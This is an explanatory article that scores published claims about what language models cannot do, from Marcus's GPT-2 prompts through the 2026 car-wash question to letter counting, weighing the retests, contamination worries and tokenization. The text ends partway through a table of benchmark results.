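# Claimed limits of language models since GPT-2: which were overcome, which persist, and how long it took

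## The claims and the rule for scoring them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Since the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, researchers and critics have published many claims about what language models cannot do, such as add two numbers, reason about causes, or count the letters in a word. Some of these claims were about the models that existed at the time, while others were about what no language model could ever do, however large. The two kinds of claim take different evidence to refute.

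### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method gives each frequent string of characters, such as a common word, its own token and splits rarer words into several. A model therefore receives "strawberry" as one or a few numbered tokens, not as ten letters.

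For a text made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, the model computes a probability one token at a time:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numerical strengths of its connections) so that the tokens that came next in the training text get higher probabilities. When a user types a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, it always picks the most probable token.

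The network uses this procedure to continue any text, whether it is "Three plus five equals", a sentence about geography, or a line from a detective novel. Whether it produces "eight" depends on what it learned from its training text.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), mentioned odd failures, such as stories in which fires burn under water. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The largest part of the training data, a filtered archive of the web, was 570 gigabytes, and training used less than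 half of it.

### Scale, and the other things that change

Scale in the strict sense means more parameters, training data and training computation, with the method otherwise unchanged. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 nearly fits this definition. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters, and Brown and colleagues changed the design only in how some layers use distant tokens. They also trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same number of tokens. If the largest version can do something that the smallest cannot, size is very probably the reason.

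Comparisons that clean are rare, because developers have several other ways to raise a score.

One method is to let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. A model that answers immediately has to do all the work inside the network before the first token of the answer appears. Written steps become part of the text that the network takes in for each later token, so a long calculation no longer has to fit into a single pass through the layers. Sometimes a user only needs to ask for this. In 2022, the prompt "Let's think step by step" became briefly famous because it raised GPT-3's scores on some well-known problem sets.

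Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write such steps at length. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that end correctly. OpenAI released the first publicly available reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean.

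Tools let software outside the network do part of the work. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a few lines of code, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text for the model to continue from. A product such as ChatGPT is a system in this sense because it combines one or more models with a chat window, web access and other software. A user who tests the product may not know which part produced the answer.

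Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Brown and colleagues say it usually uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for one task. They contrast this with few-shot prompting, where the user puts perhaps 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt and the parameters don't change. The difference matters a good deal for scoring because fine-tuning produces a new model.

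Developers now combine these methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. But size has grown too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, note that the four largest training runs up to then were all for models published in 2025. So a later model's passing a test doesn't show what caused the improvement, and critics who said that scale alone would not be enough can be right about scale even when the failure they pointed to has gone.

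### Six claims

A strong claim is that models of this kind cannot do something, however large they grow. A weak claim is that the models tested do not do it. Later models can refute a strong claim but can only make a weak one out of date, so the interesting question about a weak claim is how long it stayed true.

Most of the argument has been about five abilities, with planning as a sixth. Several of the claimed limits have a weak and a strong version, often made by different people.

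- Arithmetic has two strong claims. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, wrote in July 2020 that the sum "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". In February 2021 *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) made a narrower claim about sums with longer numbers than those in training, a problem that apparently "neither larger models, more compute, nor more data can solve".
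- On causal reasoning, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, that current systems had "no real sense of time, or place, or causality". That is the weak form. By 2022 Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, had moved to the strong one: a bigger transformer (the network design behind nearly all these models) would not on its own arrive at a causal model of the world.
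- Composition means combining parts that a model already has, such as two known facts that together answer a third question. Ofir Press and colleagues made a weak claim about it in October 2022, that GPT-3 models often have both facts and miss the combination. Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a strong one in May 2023, that transformers match fragments of solutions from their training text and so must fail as problems get longer.
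- Letter counting has no single author. Users of chatbots spread the claim in the summer of 2024, mostly with the question of how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". It was a weak claim about products on sale, though some people added that tokens make the failure unavoidable, which is a strong one.
- On reversal, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in September 2023 that a model which learns "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A". Their title speaks of language models in general, but the experiments concern the models of the day, and the claim counts here as weak.
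- On planning, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that language models "still can't plan", a weak claim by its own wording. Kambhampati's later position, from 2024, is that such models cannot plan by themselves at all.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls a failure "fundamental" when it stems from the design of the models and appears across many tasks. It also notes that researchers usually assess reasoning from models' outputs. Failures by existing models, no matter how many, are evidence only about those models. To claim that models will fail however large they become, an author needs something more, such as a trend across model sizes or a mathematical proof.

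### The scoring rule

The rule has seven steps, and the same seven apply to every claim.

1. Fix the wording and the date. Bender and Koller show why the wording comes first. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, so a model that has also had rewards for correct sums is not a "pure LM", and its success would leave their sentence standing. The date starts the clock.
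2. Choose a test that the author of the claim would have accepted. The best candidate is the author's own test. Failing that, it has to be one of equivalent kind and difficulty. For the 2021 arithmetic claim this means numbers longer than those in training; a perfect score on three-digit sums is beside the point.
3. Require fresh items, meaning questions of the same kind and difficulty that nobody had published before the model was trained.
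4. Record the conditions: immediate answer, written-out reasoning or tools, along with the prompt and the settings.
5. Assign a verdict from the table below.
6. Count the months from the publication of the claim to the first documented retest that meets the verdict's standard.
7. Name the cause of the change, if the evidence allows it.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Overcome | Later models succeed reliably on fresh items with no aid beyond the prompt |
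| Overcome with help | Success is reliable only with written-out reasoning, tools or a changed way of training; the verdict names the help |
| Patched | Later models solve the published examples but still fail on fresh items |
| Persisting | Current models still fail under the conditions of the original claim |

The third step exists because famous failures end up in the training text. Critics publish their questions, other people post the right answers, and the next model is trained on both. This can happen without cheating. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, found afterwards that a bug had let some through, and could not afford to train the model again. Marcus suggested in 2022 that a company might also add a critic's examples on purpose, and outsiders could not check because the training sets were secret. One sign of this problem is a score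 that changes with the wording of the questions. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that reasoning models' performance can fall by as much as 65% when benchmark questions are rephrased.

Scott Alexander dealt with the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022) by putting Marcus's GPT-2 questions to a newer model and trying a similar question of his own alongside each. Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out a different flaw in the method. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the newer model had got worse at the others. A fair retest therefore needs the whole set, or a new set drawn without regard to which questions the older model failed.

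Unless the conditions of a test are recorded, nobody can tell what failed. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) is a good example of recording them. Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests, nearly all run at two settings, one of them temperature zero, even though they had no access to GPT-3 and an acquaintance ran the tests for them. Much later work records less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on.

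A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If a model correctly multiplies two newly chosen seven-digit numbers, it can do that multiplication, because nobody guesses a fourteen-digit product by luck. A yes-or-no answer can be guessed, which is one reason the verdicts require reliable success. A failure has more possible explanations, and the prompt is often one of them. Alexander's model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus's test counts as wrong. When asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it answered English. People who grew up in New Jersey seldom announce that they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" was a reasonable prediction of what somebody would write.

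The evidence for the arithmetic claim has the same weakness. In one of the five continuations that Bender and Koller print, GPT-2 closes a quotation mark after "equals" and continues with a scene from a story, which is hard to call a wrong sum. Bowman (2023) makes the general point in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that brief interactions with these models are often misleading. A "persisting" verdict therefore needs more than a handful of failed prompts. The failure should persist after testers have tried reasonable rewordings within the conditions of the claim.

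The month count is an upper limit on how long a failure lasted, because it ends at the first documented retest, and a model may have had the ability for some time before anyone checked. The retest can come long after the model does when the people most eager to run it have no access. OpenAI, for example, opened GPT-3 to everyone only in November 2021, about 18 months after announcing it.

### An invented example

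Suppose that in March 2021 a critic writes that no language model, however large, will put ten words into alphabetical order, and includes forty lists that the best model of the day fails to sort. This is a strong claim, and it doesn't specify whether the model may write out intermediate steps.

In March 2022 a new model correctly sorts 38 of the 40 printed lists. A tester then writes 200 new lists, and the model correctly sorts 45 of them. The limit is scored as "patched", and the time until it is overcome is still being counted.

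In September 2023, a third model sorts 194 of 200 new lists when the prompt asks it to write out its comparisons first, but only 70 when it has to give the sorted list immediately. The claim therefore gets two verdicts. With written-out reasoning, it is "overcome with help" after 30 months. For immediate answers, the model still fails, and the verdict is "persisting" if the newest models in December 2026 also fail.

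Only the prompt changed between the scores of 70 and 194, so the written steps explain that difference, but they may not explain the whole change since 2021. Suppose somebody asks the 2021 model for the same written comparisons and gets 12 correct lists out of 200. Then the steps were not enough without a better model. If the developer has published how the two models differ, and they differ only in size, scale was the other cause. If the developer has kept the differences secret, the cause should be recorded as "written-out reasoning, plus something unknown".

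The critic's claim as printed was false, because it ruled out every model and made no exception for written steps. If it had said "without any working", only the immediate answers would count, and the critic would be right so far.

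## Critics' test questions and later models' answers

In January 2020, Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of simple sentences to complete. It continued "I have four plates and put one cookie on each" with a total of 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It gave five as the total for two trophies on a table plus one more. It completed "A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out leaving roughly" with "6-8 drops of beer". People have since tried these prompts on newer models, along with a larger set that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote for GPT-3, and the answers now span three generations of OpenAI's models.

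### The GPT-2 prompts

Marcus's essay in The Gradient starts with questions GPT-2 answered well, giving Greek as the language of a speaker who grew up in Athens and Mandarin for one from Shanghai. For five less obvious places, it got only Figueres, in Spain, right, and its answer for Mykonos was "fluent Creole". Its answers also changed from run to run. The language a man from Delphi most likely spoke was Greek in one run, Latin in another and "Coptic Arabic" in a third. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 predicted plausible words without working out what had happened in the story.

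Marcus posted the first examples on Twitter in October 2019. By his account, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded that the problem was limited to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus replied that the same problem occurred with locations, causes and medical advice.

GPT-3 appeared a few months after the essay. In the summer of 2020, one early user asked it six questions modelled on Marcus's, set in a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking. It answered five correctly but said that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies in total. Another user needed about twenty attempts to get the right total for four plates with two cookies each. The Hawking setting makes a correct answer the most likely continuation, whereas GPT-2 had received openings without such a setting, which could just as well have come from a joke.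 GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in little except size, so size probably explains much of the improvement, but a fairer comparison would include GPT-2's answers to the Hawking version.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried Marcus's exact wording on a newer version of GPT-3. Of the nine failed prompts that Astral Codex Ten reprints, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. It answered both number prompts correctly. But it placed keys left in a pub in the speaker's purse, and said that a broken bottle still held a third of a litre. The keys error is a problem for LeCun's explanation, since that prompt has nothing to do with numbers. Alexander blamed the wording, because people who say where their keys are "now" usually mean that the keys have moved. When he asked a plain question instead, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar.

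### Two retests in one month

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) reported a second round of failures, this time by GPT-3. The prompts were longer, and most were small stories about everyday life. In one, somebody absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 has the host cut the door in half with a table saw. In 157 runs of about 80 prompts, Marcus and Davis recorded 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

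These counts do not estimate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, because Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that got reasonable answers and kept no record of them. The blogger nostalgebraist rightly objected to this selection. Marcus and Davis had already conceded the point, calling their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraging researchers from using the set to measure progress.

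A close relative of GPT-3 had already failed every prompt on the list, yet GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the runs. Many of the failures in the game must therefore have come from its settings or an unlucky draw rather than from something the model could never do.

In June 2022 Alexander retested six of the failures from the magazine article on the newer GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of six, which suggested that most of the problems had gone. Within days, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reported a rerun of the whole set, which suggested that hardly anything had changed. The 80 prompts produced 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, raising the success rate from 45% to 50%.

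The six prompts that both retests used show where the disagreement came from.

| Prompt | GPT-3, August 2020 | Alexander's grade, June 2022 | Davis and Marcus's grade, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Right | Flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | The host saws the door in half | Right | Success |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court | Half right | Failure |
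| Buying Jack a top when he has one | The speakers go round in circles | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The story turns to a cremation company | Right | Success |

If a flawed answer counts as half a mark, Davis and Marcus's grades add up to 3.5 and Alexander's to 4.5, so the two sides were fairly close on the same questions. Most of the overall gap between them came from the 74 prompts that Alexander didn't run.

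Davis and Marcus's full list included the prompt "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." GPT-3 correctly gave seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022. A retest of only its former failures would leave out this prompt.

Their records from 2020 show another problem with testing only failures. They had run most prompts at two settings, and two of Alexander's six had failed at only one of them. The original GPT-3 continued the lemonade story sensibly at temperature zero, with the cigarette butt stuck in the glass. It handled the dining table prompt acceptably at the other setting, where the host had to take the table apart. So the 2020 model could already produce acceptable answers to two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed. When a model's answers vary this much, retesting only its failures will show some improvement even if the model hasn't changed.

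Davis and Marcus's count has weaknesses too. They failed any answer that contained a clear error. In one story, a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for the soup. The 2022 model suggested asking for a spoon or, if there were none, a fork, and it failed because of the fork. In another, a woman adopts a dog from a family whose daughter is allergic to it. The model's continuation failed because, in its last clause, the dog and the daughter become best friends. With 80 prompts, chance alone can easily move a success rate by five or six percentage points, so the rise from 45% to 50% is compatible with no progress or with a good deal of it. The count also missed improvements that Davis and Marcus saw in the 2022 model, which gave fewer bizarre answers, kept to the subject and varied less between runs.

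Alexander's post "AI Size Solves Flubs" argued that each failure Marcus found went away within a year or two in the next, larger model. Size is a good explanation for the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but a poor one for the improvement between 2020 and 2022, because the training method also changed. Alexander described the newer model as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

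### Published questions as training data

In March 2023 another user gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts that Alexander had reprinted, asked for short answers, and judged every answer correct. By then the GPT-3 prompts had been online for about two and a half years and the GPT-2 prompts for just over three, along with much commentary on why the earlier answers were wrong.

Suspicion about this began before GPT-4. *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, described reruns of published prompts, some of them from Marcus and Davis. When asked to explain a supposed effect of Donald Trump's tweets, GPT-3 had once given a new absurd answer on every run, including a story about the prices of corn and krill. By March 2022 it gave the same sensible reply every time, that nobody knew of a reason for the correlation. This change makes it natural to suspect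 that somebody supplied the answer.

A more innocent explanation for the sameness is that the newer model's replies varied less. Alexander ran the story of the lawyer's bathing suit separately from Davis and Marcus, and the first fifteen words of the two replies were almost identical. Both replies were poor, and nobody would have written a bad answer into the training data on purpose.

Defenders of the retests also pointed out that Alexander had found no sign of cheating when he tried his own variants of the GPT-2 prompts. A few people reworded some of the prompts for GPT-4 and got equally good answers. Others argued that a model trained on the critics' posts would learn the wrong answers, because the posts quote those answers. Marcus and Davis's list weakens this argument because it also explains what a right answer would be, for example that one should tip the table on its side or take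 off its legs.

Davis and Marcus's own results are the best evidence against deliberate patching. Their full list had been public for nearly two years when they reran it, and the model still failed 40% of it. If OpenAI had been repairing published failures one by one, fewer should have remained. Fifteen right answers to fifteen famous questions are still weak evidence about GPT-4's common sense in general, because the training data could have raised the score even if nobody intended it to.

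### Examples and kinds of failure

In the reply to Alexander, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but claimed that the same kinds of failure remained. Marcus listed six: failures in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, failures to keep track of objects and people, and sudden changes of subject. Marcus thought all six arose because a language model has no model of the world behind its words.

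Within minutes of trying the "Let's think step by step" prompt, Davis found another question that GPT-3 got wrong. He wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, after writing that somebody would have to bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, Marcus and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty. The two disagreed less about how the next model would perform than about what its failures would mean. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the previous one's blunders, and added that even if it did, this would not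 show that the models were approaching general intelligence. Alexander had said something similar, so the retests could not have settled that question for either Pinker or him.

The bet would have been a poor test because it specified no failure rate. Finding "lots" of failures in a day of searching could mean that a model fails half the time or only once in a hundred questions. If a kind of failure persists, its rate should be measurable on new questions with known answers.

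Two other well-known examples began as predictions about what models would get wrong. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought that no text explains this, so no language model would ever learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000". Users later got the right answer from ChatGPT and, from March 2023, from GPT-4. One right answer doesn't prove a general grasp of physics, but it does mean that either some text describes this case or a model can infer it from related descriptions.

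The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull made the other prediction in *The New York Times* in March 2023. They wrote, without testing it, that a system like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, rather than that other people can't reason with him. Within days, readers typed the sentence into ChatGPT and reported that it gave the correct reading. The op-ed's main argument, about whether such systems can explain anything, doesn't depend on this example.

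### The car-wash question

A new question like Marcus's spread in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon. The model has to say whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The poster had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Commentators linked the mistake to the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how a machine could work out which unstated facts matter to a task.

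Four days after the post, Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reported results from 53 models that the company Opper offers through one service. On a single run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose to drive. On ten further runs, only five models did so every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the much older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 chose to drive seven times out of ten. Its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did, nor did 31 other models. Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, with the same two options and no further context, and 71.5% of them chose to drive.

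No developer can train and release a model in four days, so the five reliable models did not get their answers from the viral post. The failure was common among models in February 2026 but never universal.

Reasoning often helped. Wunderlich's test included two variants of Grok-4-1, one with reasoning and one without. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks typed a version of the question into ordinary chat windows in May 2026, once for each model and setting.

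| Model | Reasoning off or fast mode | Reasoning on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-1 | 0 of 10 right | 8 of 10 right | Wunderlich |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 | Wrong | Right | Horrocks |
| GPT-5.4 | Wrong | Wrong | Horrocks |
| Qwen Max-Preview | Wrong | Right | Horrocks |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Wrong | Wrong | Horrocks |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | Right | Right | Horrocks |

With reasoning off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, which suggests that they count as one failure rather than four. Reasoning could also make an answer worse. In April 2026, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". It got the question right in May, after an update whose purpose is unknown outside the company. Newer versions were not always better, either. Mistral's new default model failed in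 all three of its modes, while the previous one had been right in two.

Most entries in the table rest on a single run, so they are weak evidence about any one model. The answer also depends heavily on the text around the question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the question on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, under different instructions. With a short structured prompt called STAR, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. When the same instructions sat inside a long prompt of the kind commercial products use, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer therefore reflects the model, the prompt and the product together, and the person who posts it often knows only the last few words of the prompt.

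A right answer can also mislead, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the next ten runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

A model that treats driving as the safe answer to every walk-or-drive question gets the car wash question right without considering that the car has to be there. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, paired each question with a near copy in which the hidden condition no longer applies, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes the condition into account should change its answer. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, had human raters check them before querying any model, and then collected seven answers per question from each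 of ten models.

Overall, the best models did about as well as people. The raters chose the action that the hidden condition requires in 96.5% of ratings when the condition applied and 9.8% when it didn't. These figures slightly overstate the raters' accuracy, because their agreement also decided which pairs stayed in the set. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose that action 99% and 12% of the time, a slightly wider gap. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted as if a condition applied in 18% of cases where it didn't. GPT-5.4 did so in 31%.

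Most of the errors came on questions of the car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 answered these correctly in 47% of samples and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Because the questions were new, had human-checked answers and were put to the model versions available in July 2026, the results are much better evidence that this kind of failure persists than another screenshot would be. Li and colleagues also told four of the models to think step by step, which made almost no difference to any of them. They ran the models at their default reasoning settings, so this doesn't contradict Horrocks's results from switching reasoning on and off.

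Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, report much lower scores on 1,145 impossible requests surrounded by irrelevant numbers. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The model has to identify the problem and refuse to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 54.8% of the requests and GPT-5.5 for 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models stayed below 30%. But Wu and colleagues had tried each candidate request on a strong reasoning model and kept the ones it failed, much as Marcus and Davis had done with AI Dungeon. They say that the set exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Since every request contains a trap, a model that treated every request as flawed would also do well.

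Many of the failed answers mentioned the obstacle and then gave the plan anyway. When Wu and colleagues followed up by removing the story and asking about the missing condition, the models could usually state it. These results fit poorly with Marcus's explanation that the models lack the relevant knowledge of the world, but fairly well with his other complaint, that they can't be relied on to use it.

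The original question is no longer much of a test. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an open poll of 35 models, 22 still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. But in Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, a session with four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all recommended driving. Claude Fable 5 called the problem "a classic trick question", which might mean that the question was in its training data. In a third session, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, recommended driving and clearly drew on published accounts of the "car wash test", which it cited.

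### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, January 2020 | Overcome | 38 | Mostly scale |
| The six GPT-3 failures that Alexander retested, August 2020 | Overcome | 31 | Further training, plus something unknown |
| LeCun's object on a pushed table, January 2022 | Overcome | About 14 | Unknown |
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's sentence, March 2023 | Overcome | 0 | None needed |
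| The car-wash question, February 2026 | Patched | 5, for the published question | Reasoning in some models, unknown in others |
| Marcus's claim that the kinds of failure remain, June 2022 | Persisting for practical reasoning | 49 at the latest test | |

The first two verdicts rest on GPT-4's answers in March 2023. The evidence from fresh questions is thin in both cases, consisting of Alexander's own variants, which he ran on an earlier model, and a few rewordings for GPT-4. Although GPT-4 had more kinds of training than GPT-2, the GPT-2 prompts count as "overcome" rather than "overcome with help" because GPT-3 had answered most questions of that sort in 2020 with only a better-framed prompt. The second verdict covers only the six prompts. The other 74 or so were not repeated in March 2023, and half of the full set had still produced failures or flawed answers nine months earlier.

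The verdict "patched" is provisional for the car wash question, because the four models that answered it correctly in Opper's session are newer than any that Li and colleagues or Wu and colleagues tested, and they may do better on new questions too. Claude Opus 4.6 already answered all of Li and colleagues' questions correctly when the hidden condition applied. GPT-5.4 and several others did not, so the failure depends a good deal on the model.

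The last verdict depends on whether critics can still find many failures, the test Marcus proposed in 2022. They can, but questions that models fail have become harder to write. In 2020, a question about a plate of cookies was enough to make a model fail, whereas Wu and colleagues later needed an automated process that rewrote each request until a strong model failed it.

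## Counting letters: a failure seen in deployed chatbots

Anyone can make up a new question about the letters in a word and check the answer, so ordinary users did more to publicise this failure than critics with prepared test sets. Complaints about GPT-4 began in the spring of 2023, when Marcus wrote on Twitter that it could not understand the word "third". Another user asked it, "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence." GPT-4 answered "i", which is the third letter of "third", but the third word is "the", so the correct answer was "e".

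Users were already arguing about the cause. One blamed tokens and expected a model that reads single letters to have no trouble. Another pointed out that spaces separate words clearly, so tokens should not stop a model from counting words.

### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" spread in the summer of 2024. A blog post of 10 August, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), discusses a conversation from Mastodon in which ChatGPT answered two and said it was sure. Asked about the two halves, it counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still maintained that the whole word had only two. On 27 August, TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (2024) reported that GPT-4o and Claude both answered "two".

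Within weeks, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly, as Liang (2024) noted in a 12 September update to *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry*. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that the model needed around 22 seconds.

The next public failure came on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 appeared. That evening the sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and kept to that answer when challenged. Sherwood News reported the post and added that GPT-5 had put Indiana and Illinois on a list of states with an R in their names. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that chooses between a quick response and longer thinking, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later said that the part that makes this choice had been broken. That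 can't be the whole explanation, because a blogger who sent the question directly to the chat version of GPT-5 also got many wrong answers.

On 28 April 2026 the ChatGPT account on X announced that "at long last" ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". People replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly counted only one in that word. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 counted two.

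The latest well-known case is from September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip in which ChatGPT's Voice mode counts three e's in "seventeen", spells the word correctly, and still says three. An OpenAI employee explained that Voice runs an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but did not do so here.

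### How tokens hide the letters

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". Counting the r's then takes four steps.

1. The tokenizer replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary. The network receives three numbers and no letters.
2. The network looks up a list of values for each number. It learned these values in training, and they contain information about spelling only to the extent that spelling helped it predict text.
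3. From these values it has to recover that "st" has no r, "raw" has one and "berry" has two.
4. It has to add zero, one and two.

When the model answers immediately, the network has to do the third and fourth steps on its own. If the model first writes the word out as separate letters, each letter becomes its own token, and the network can count tokens it receives directly. The network must still have learned the spelling, but it can produce it one letter at a time. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* recommends using two prompts, one to get the letters in order and another to get the number of r's in the list. ChatGPT with GPT-4 or GPT-4o then answers three.

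A wrong count has two proposed explanations. One is that the letters don't reach the network, so the mistake isn't evidence about its reasoning. The other is that the model can't reliably carry out a simple procedure, even when it has the letters. Experiments can distinguish these explanations because they involve failures at different steps.

### Spelling and counting tested separately

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested language models on the spelling of their tokens. The benchmark has 14 kinds of question, such as spelling out "there", deleting every "e" from it, or adding a "b" after every "e" (examples from *StochasTok*, 2025). Most of the models seemed to have information about how their tokens were spelled but failed to use it when they had to change a word.

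The best evidence that tokenization causes letter-counting errors comes from models that read text as bytes, which in English means one letter at a time. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports CUTE scores for both byte-based and token-based models.

| Task | Token-based models | Byte-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling ordinary words | 52–82% | 99.8–100% |
| Spelling random strings | 99–99.8% | 99–100% |
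| Saying whether a word contains a letter | 67–79% | 99–100% |
| Swapping letters | 3–18% | 99.5–100% |

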